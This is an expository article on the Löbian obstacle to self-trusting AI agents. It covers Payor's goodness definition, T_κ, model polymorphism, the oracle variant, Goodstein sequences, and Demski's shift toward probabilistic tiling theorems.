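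Löb's theorem can even help an agent accept a successor. Let Y be a rewritten version of X that follows the same rule with respect to itself. If PA proves that X and Y are equally safe, then they accept the same programs and so are equally safe. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they are equally safe, so X accepts Y. A program that recognised only exact copies of its own code would reject Y.

The post leaves open whether the rule is related to Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism. Both count steps, and in both the count drops by one when an agent relies on a successor's proof. But the rule's step count n is an ordinary variable, and PA needs no new constant or axioms. X also never proves itself safe. PA cannot prove even that X is safe for two steps. If PA were inconsistent, X would accept every program, including those that refuse chocolate, so a proof that X is safe for two steps would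 also prove that PA is consistent. An agent that uses T<sub>κ</sub> proves its successors safe for κ steps and can apply the same standard to its other actions. Apart from judging programs, X faces only one question in the chocolate game, and it already has the right answer.

Wei proposed an alternative rule by email, in which X accepts Y if PA proves that Y always says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that X would accept. This also works without a step count, since every later program in the chain is one that X itself would have accepted. cousin_it showed that the two rules are not equivalent by finding a program that the step-counting rule accepts and Wei's does not.

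### Proving that safety proofs will exist

In May 2025 Payor returned to the chocolate game with a different definition of a good program. The usual definition calls a program good if every chain of accepted successors keeps saying yes to chocolate. Löb's theorem prevents an agent that accepts only provably good programs, in this sense, from accepting itself. Payor's definition requires less:

X is good if it says yes to chocolate and, whenever it accepts a program Y, there is a proof that Y is good.

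The word "good" also appears in its own definition, but only inside a statement about proofs, which Gödel's coding allows. Payor's agent says yes to chocolate, and it accepts Y exactly when its theory proves that Y is good in this sense. To show that the agent itself is good, the theory has to prove that if the agent accepts Y, there is a proof that Y is good. This follows immediately from the agent's rule for accepting, so the agent accepts a copy of itself.

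The looser criterion discussed earlier, which counted an action as acceptable if it was safe or provably acceptable, accepted every action. Payor's definition joins its two conditions with "and" instead of "or", so a program that refuses chocolate is never good. If the theory is sound, an outsider can follow the chain from one agent to the next and conclude that all of them say yes, but the agent itself cannot conclude this. It knows that each successor will come with a proof. Its designers have decided that this is enough, much as Weaver's box rule lets an agent act on a statement that is only assertible.

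One commenter worried that more than one predicate might fit the circular definition, so that an agent would trust copies of itself but not variants built with another predicate. The commenter withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem implies that all such predicates are provably equivalent. Payor's agent also accepts the original kind of agent, which requires a proof of goodness in the usual sense.

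Payor nevertheless calls the method brittle. A program might accept Y after proving that a proof of Y's goodness exists, without having that proof. This program is harmless if the theory is sound, but to accept it, Payor's agent would have to show that whenever the theory proves that such a proof exists, it does exist. This is another instance of the soundness schema, which the theory cannot prove.

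Payor suspects that the trouble arises when a proof of fixed length has to guarantee the soundness of all future proofs, however long. He hopes for a theory that keeps better track of proof lengths or levels of self-trust, and sees Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism as one source of ideas. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) deals with proof length, and its parameter, unlike κ, limits the number of characters in a proof. Payor also considered letting the agent accept any number of nested statements that a proof exists, but thought this would probably amount to assuming a finite number of levels of soundness and have its own difficulties.

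## What the constructions share, and how each falls short of full self-trust

Payor's agent knows that each successor will come with a proof, but it cannot infer that the successor is good. Whether this counts as trusting itself depends on what self-trust includes. In their 2013 paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked for four things:

- Endless trust: an agent can approve a successor that reasons as it does, that successor can approve another, and so on without end.
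- Trust in general statements: an agent that believes "for every n, there is a proof that n has property P" can also believe that every n has P.
- Trust on inspection: an agent that reads its own program, and sees that the program acts on proofs in a certain theory, still trusts the program.
- Trust in outside machines: if an agent comes across a machine that finds proofs in the agent's own theory, it trusts the machine's results as much as its own.

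An agent that uses only PA or ZFC will not build even a copy of itself, so it cannot trust an endless chain of successors. T<sub>κ</sub>, model polymorphism and Squark's oracle variant all allow endless chains, but each falls short of full self-trust in other ways.

### Every Goodstein sequence is provably finite

Goodstein sequences show how an agent can believe that each case is provable without being able to believe the general statement. Each sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next number. That number is written in powers of 3, and replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the one after it, and so on.

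If the starting number is 3, the first step turns 2 + 1 into 3 + 1, and subtracting 1 leaves 3. The next step turns this 3 into a 4, and subtracting 1 leaves 3 again. The base is now 4, which is larger than 3, so the remaining steps only subtract 1, and the sequence falls to 2, 1 and 0. If the starting number is 4, or 2<sup>2</sup>, the first step gives 3<sup>3</sup> − 1 = 26. The sequence continues with 41, 60 and 83, and the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has more than 121 million digits.

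Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. Replacing the base with the infinite ordinal ω at every stage gives a sequence of ordinals that falls at each step, and such a sequence must end. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this theorem. For any particular starting number, the ordinals stay below a bound under which PA can prove that falling sequences end, but no single bound of this kind works for all starting numbers.

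Let g(n) be the statement that the sequence starting at n reaches 0, and let PA be the base theory of T<sub>κ</sub>.

1. PA proves "for every n, PA proves g(n)", because there is a mechanical recipe for writing the proof for each n.
2. T<sub>κ</sub> contains PA, so it proves "for every n, T<sub>κ</sub> proves g(n)".
3. By the extra axiom for g(x), which does not contain κ, if κ > 0 and T<sub>κ</sub> proves g(n), then g(n) is true. This holds for every n.
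4. So T<sub>κ</sub> proves "if κ > 0, every Goodstein sequence reaches 0".
5. T<sub>κ</sub> does not prove "every Goodstein sequence reaches 0", because this statement is κ-free and PA does not prove it.

An agent using this theory believes that each sequence is provably finite. It can believe that all of them are finite only on the condition that κ > 0, which it can never establish.

A stronger base theory settles this example, since ZFC and HOL both prove Goodstein's theorem, but the gap reappears for other statements. Take any consistent theory T that contains PA and whose axioms a computer can recognise, and let c(n) be the statement that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in T. T proves "for every n, T proves c(n)" by considering two cases. If n does not code such a proof, T proves c(n) by calculation. If n does code one, T proves everything, including c(n). But if T could also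 prove "for every n, c(n)", it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

A theory of this kind can therefore have complete trust in general statements only under an extra condition. For T<sub>κ</sub>, the condition is κ > 0. For model polymorphism, it is the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal larger than ind, which lets HOL conclude that inner HOL is consistent. The oracle variant uses the same theory as T<sub>κ</sub>, so its agents can't prove anything more, but they can ask the oracle whether κ > 0, get the answer yes, and act on Goodstein's theorem.

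Even without an oracle, the condition κ > 0 restricts what an agent can believe more than what it can do. Suppose a device checks one number at each step to see whether it codes a proof of a contradiction in T<sub>κ</sub>, and sets the room on fire if it finds one. An agent considers switching the device on at time t, with the first check at t + 1. If κ is 0, the agent has to prove only that the room is safe at time t, before the device has checked anything. If κ > 0, T<sub>κ</sub> is consistent, so the device never finds a contradiction. The agent can therefore prove that the room is safe up to time t + κ, so it may switch on the device, although it cannot prove that T<sub>κ</sub> is consistent.

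### Reading one's own program

An agent that uses T<sub>κ</sub> and reads its own program learns that the program acts only on proofs in T<sub>κ</sub>. If the program acts at time t + 1 or later, the argument for building a child applies, and the agent can prove that leaving the program running keeps the world safe up to time t + κ.

The agent's present action is different. The agent's program would do b at time t only with a proof that b is safe up to t + κ, but from this the axioms let the agent conclude only that b is safe up to t + κ − 1, and only if κ > 0. If they let it conclude that b is safe up to t + κ, Löb's theorem would make T<sub>κ</sub> prove that every action is safe. The weaker conclusion does the agent no harm, because when it acts it has the proof for b itself and doesn't need to argue from the fact that a proof exists.

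In model polymorphism, a version of the operating system can likewise approve a copy of itself, because inner HOL can carry out the designers' argument.

The oracle variant fails this test if the agent inspects the oracle as well as the program. The agent would find that the oracle always answers yes. Since it also assumes the answers are correct, it would reach a contradiction, from which it could prove any action acceptable. The design therefore requires that the agents never learn how the oracle works.

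### Taking a machine's word

The lost step can matter when the agent relies on an outside machine. Suppose a machine in the lever room reports, at time 0, that T<sub>κ</sub> proves "pulling the green lever at time 1 keeps the room safe up to time 1 + κ". Agent A has inspected the machine and knows that it reports only real theorems, but the machine does not display the proof.

Let κ be 3. At time 1, A needs a guarantee up to time 4 before it may pull the lever, but it can rely on the report only up to time 3. If A had found the same proof itself, it could have pulled the lever. At time 0, however, A may build a robot that will pull the lever at time 1 on the basis of the machine's report, because at time 0 A needs a guarantee only up to time 3. This also works when κ is 0, since the robot has not acted by time 0. A therefore trusts the machine as much as it would trust a child, but less than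 it trusts a proof it has found itself.

The operating system's installer checks every proof itself, so it doesn't matter who found the proof. Suppose a programmer wants to skip the check and accept version v because a reliable machine reports a proof of "for every t: LCA t → Safe t v". The reflection principle gives only "for every t: LCA (t+1) → Safe t v", which assumes one more cardinal than is available for installing v now. But the programmer can first install a version w that accepts the machine's reports from then on. For w to be safe for t + 1 updates, v has to be safe for only t updates, so the weaker statement is enough. The system can therefore trust the machine one handover later, as in the lever room.

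In the oracle variant, an outside machine might have its own oracle. Squark did not fully solve the problem of validating a new oracle, so this case remains undecided.

| | T<sub>κ</sub> | Model polymorphism | Oracle variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless trust | Met, but each agent's guarantee covers only κ steps | Met, but a guarantee for t updates assumes LCA t | Met in practice, though the agents expect the chain to end |
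| Trust in general statements | Failed, except on the condition κ > 0 | Failed, except with a further cardinal | Failed in what agents can prove, but they can act on a yes from the oracle |
| Trust on inspection | Met for later actions | Met for later versions | Failed if the agent inspects the oracle |
| Trust in outside machines | Failed for immediate actions, met for the next agent's | Failed for the present update, met for the next | Undecided |

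### A count that falls at each handover

All three constructions contain a count that falls by one when an agent relies on its successor's proofs. In T<sub>κ</sub> and the oracle variant this count is κ, and in model polymorphism it is the number of nested cardinals. The count must have a lowest value, because the argument for trusting the proofs starts there and works upwards.

A system can also make the count explicit. Fallenstein and Kumar compare their work with an extension of the theorem prover Nuprl that lets a user infer a statement from a proof that the statement is provable. Each use of this rule has a level, and the proof it relies on may use the rule only at lower levels. An inference at level 5 can therefore depend on one at level 4, which can depend on one at level 3, and so on down to level 0. This is the finite tower again, and an agent that labelled its handovers this way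 would know how many it had left.

Agents that use T<sub>κ</sub> or model polymorphism cannot read off such a number. T<sub>κ</sub> puts no limit on κ, and if enough strongly inaccessible cardinals exist, HOL cannot prove an upper limit on how many can be nested. Because the agents cannot bound the count, the last agent in a long chain can use the same rule as the first.

### Is κ a reasonable thing to believe in?

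An agent that uses T<sub>κ</sub> treats κ as a definite number. The theory proves that κ is either even or odd and that it is either greater than a million or not, but it never proves which. No experiment could settle these questions, because nothing in the lever room depends on κ. But the agent's goal does depend on κ, so at time 0 agent A can say only that a fire at time 100 would matter if κ is at least 100. It is strange for an agent to care about the world up to a definite time and be unable, in principle, to learn anything about when that time is.

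The construction works only if the agents don't know how large κ is. Suppose the agents in the lever room learned that κ is at most 4. Before pulling the red lever at time 1, B would then need to prove the room safe only up to time 5. The fire starts at time 6, so B could pull the lever.

Giving the agents probabilities for κ would also weaken their caution. If they assigned probability 1/2<sup>k</sup> to κ being at least k, a fire 20 steps away would violate their goal with a probability of less than one in a million, about the weight it had under the discounting scheme with weights 1/2, 1/4 and so on. An agent that needs a proof covering every possible κ cannot discount a late fire in this way.

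Yudkowsky and Herreshoff respond to the objection by saying that T<sub>κ</sub> is meant to show that agents that share one sound theory can approve one another without end, despite Löb's theorem. They do not offer it as a model of how a mind should think. This is a good answer to anyone who thought Löb's theorem ruled out such agents altogether, but it leaves open what a more natural agent would believe.

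Model polymorphism uses an ordinary variable t in place of κ, but it still depends implicitly on a number. Let the height of a set μ with room for ind be the largest t for which LCA t μ holds, or infinity if there is no largest. The installer's statement then means that v is safe for as many updates as the height of μ. When the reflection principle moves from μ to a smaller set inside it, the height may drop by one, just as T<sub>κ</sub> moves from κ to κ − 1.

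Height is easier to make sense of than κ, because mathematicians can look for arguments about it. Height can also be infinite, in which case the guarantee covers any number of updates, whereas κ is always finite.

The oddity is now in the set theory, because a guarantee about a file depends on how large infinite sets can be. This isn't strange to someone who already accepts that a Mahlo cardinal exists, but if a reader doubts that strongly inaccessible cardinals exist, the theorem guarantees only that the first version behaves until its first update, which the designers had already checked.

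### Demski's turn to probabilities

Some researchers now think that agents should not rely on proofs in this way. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Abram Demski, who studies the theory of agents, invited others to work on tiling and wrote that he knew of nobody else from the earlier research still pursuing it. A commenter asked how much the Löbian obstacle mattered if designers could keep some top level of the system fixed, much as the operating system's simpler rule keeps the installer fixed.

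Demski replied that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach. Probabilistic results seemed strong enough to him, with "much less suspicious-looking solutions". He also thought that expected value described agents better, and that it was better to prove safety properties of a whole system than to prove a safety statement about every action. He still expected reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, but hoped to replace Löb's theorem there with a related result, Payor's Lemma.

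The complaint about suspicious solutions applies most clearly to κ. The preference for system-wide properties also counts against any other agent that must find a proof before each action, whatever theory it uses.

In 2018, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* described the probabilistic approach as far less explored than the proof-based one, where researchers knew a fair amount about finite chains of agents. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. By their definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They cite Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

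Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. In one version, it chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. If outcomes depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could plan the same behaviour without modification. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. An agent that plans everything in advance has no later decisions to trust, whereas the Vingean principle requires trust in decisions the agent cannot predict.

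The other version chooses one response at a time, which creates a coordination problem. Suppose the agent must choose a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It receives $10 if it chooses green both times, $5 if it chooses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be red with probability 0.9, red is worth $4.50 on average and green only $1, so it chooses red. It would do better to modify itself into an agent that always chooses green. The theorem therefore has to assume that such coordination problems do not arise.

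It also assumes that each self-modification changes only one of the agent's responses. The proof then compares forcing a later choice with leaving it open.

1. Forcing a later choice has the same expected utility as leaving the program alone and making that choice anyway.
2. The best later choice is at least as good as the forced one.
3. The agent expects its later decision rule to do at least as well as the best choice, even though it does not know which choice that will be.
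4. The agent knows that it will follow this rule, so leaving its program alone is at least as good as forcing the choice.

Line 3 introduces the trust as an assumption about the agent's own estimates. Demski and colleagues concede that this assumption is strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. They also describe the limits on self-modification as severe.

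The probabilistic approach has no κ and loses no step at a handover, but it gives an outside observer less assurance than T<sub>κ</sub> does, because its theorem concerns only the agent's own expectations. An agent with badly mistaken expectations could meet all the assumptions and see no reason to change a harmful program.

Payor raised this issue in May 2025, after a commenter suggested that an agent might accept successors that are only very likely to be safe. The commenter proposed shrinking the permitted risk with each generation. If it is 0.5% for the first successor and halves each time after that, the total risk over an endless chain is at most 1%. With a constant risk of 0.1% per generation, the chance of being safe after 1,000 generations would be only about 37%. The permitted risk in this proposal is also a quantity that falls at each handover, although it never reaches zero.

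Payor agreed that realistic agents may need probabilities but asked why anyone should trust them to be sensible about safety. The best candidate he knew was logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. A logical inductor comes to expect its future probabilities to agree with its present ones. But as Payor understands it, this guarantee holds only in the long run and allows a finite amount of bad behaviour along the way. He thought logic should also be able to achieve anything that probabilistic reasoning could here, once researchers found the missing pieces.

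Demski has continued this work using probabilities. His *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026) describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, which he considers an incremental improvement. The first paper treated self-modification as a separate kind of action that always works as intended, while the second allows any action to have a chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

Abram Demski has since given less priority to perfecting decision theory, according to an undated profile by the research mentoring programme MATS. He now uses logical induction to model two bounded reasoners, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other AI progress, and asks when one should trust the other.
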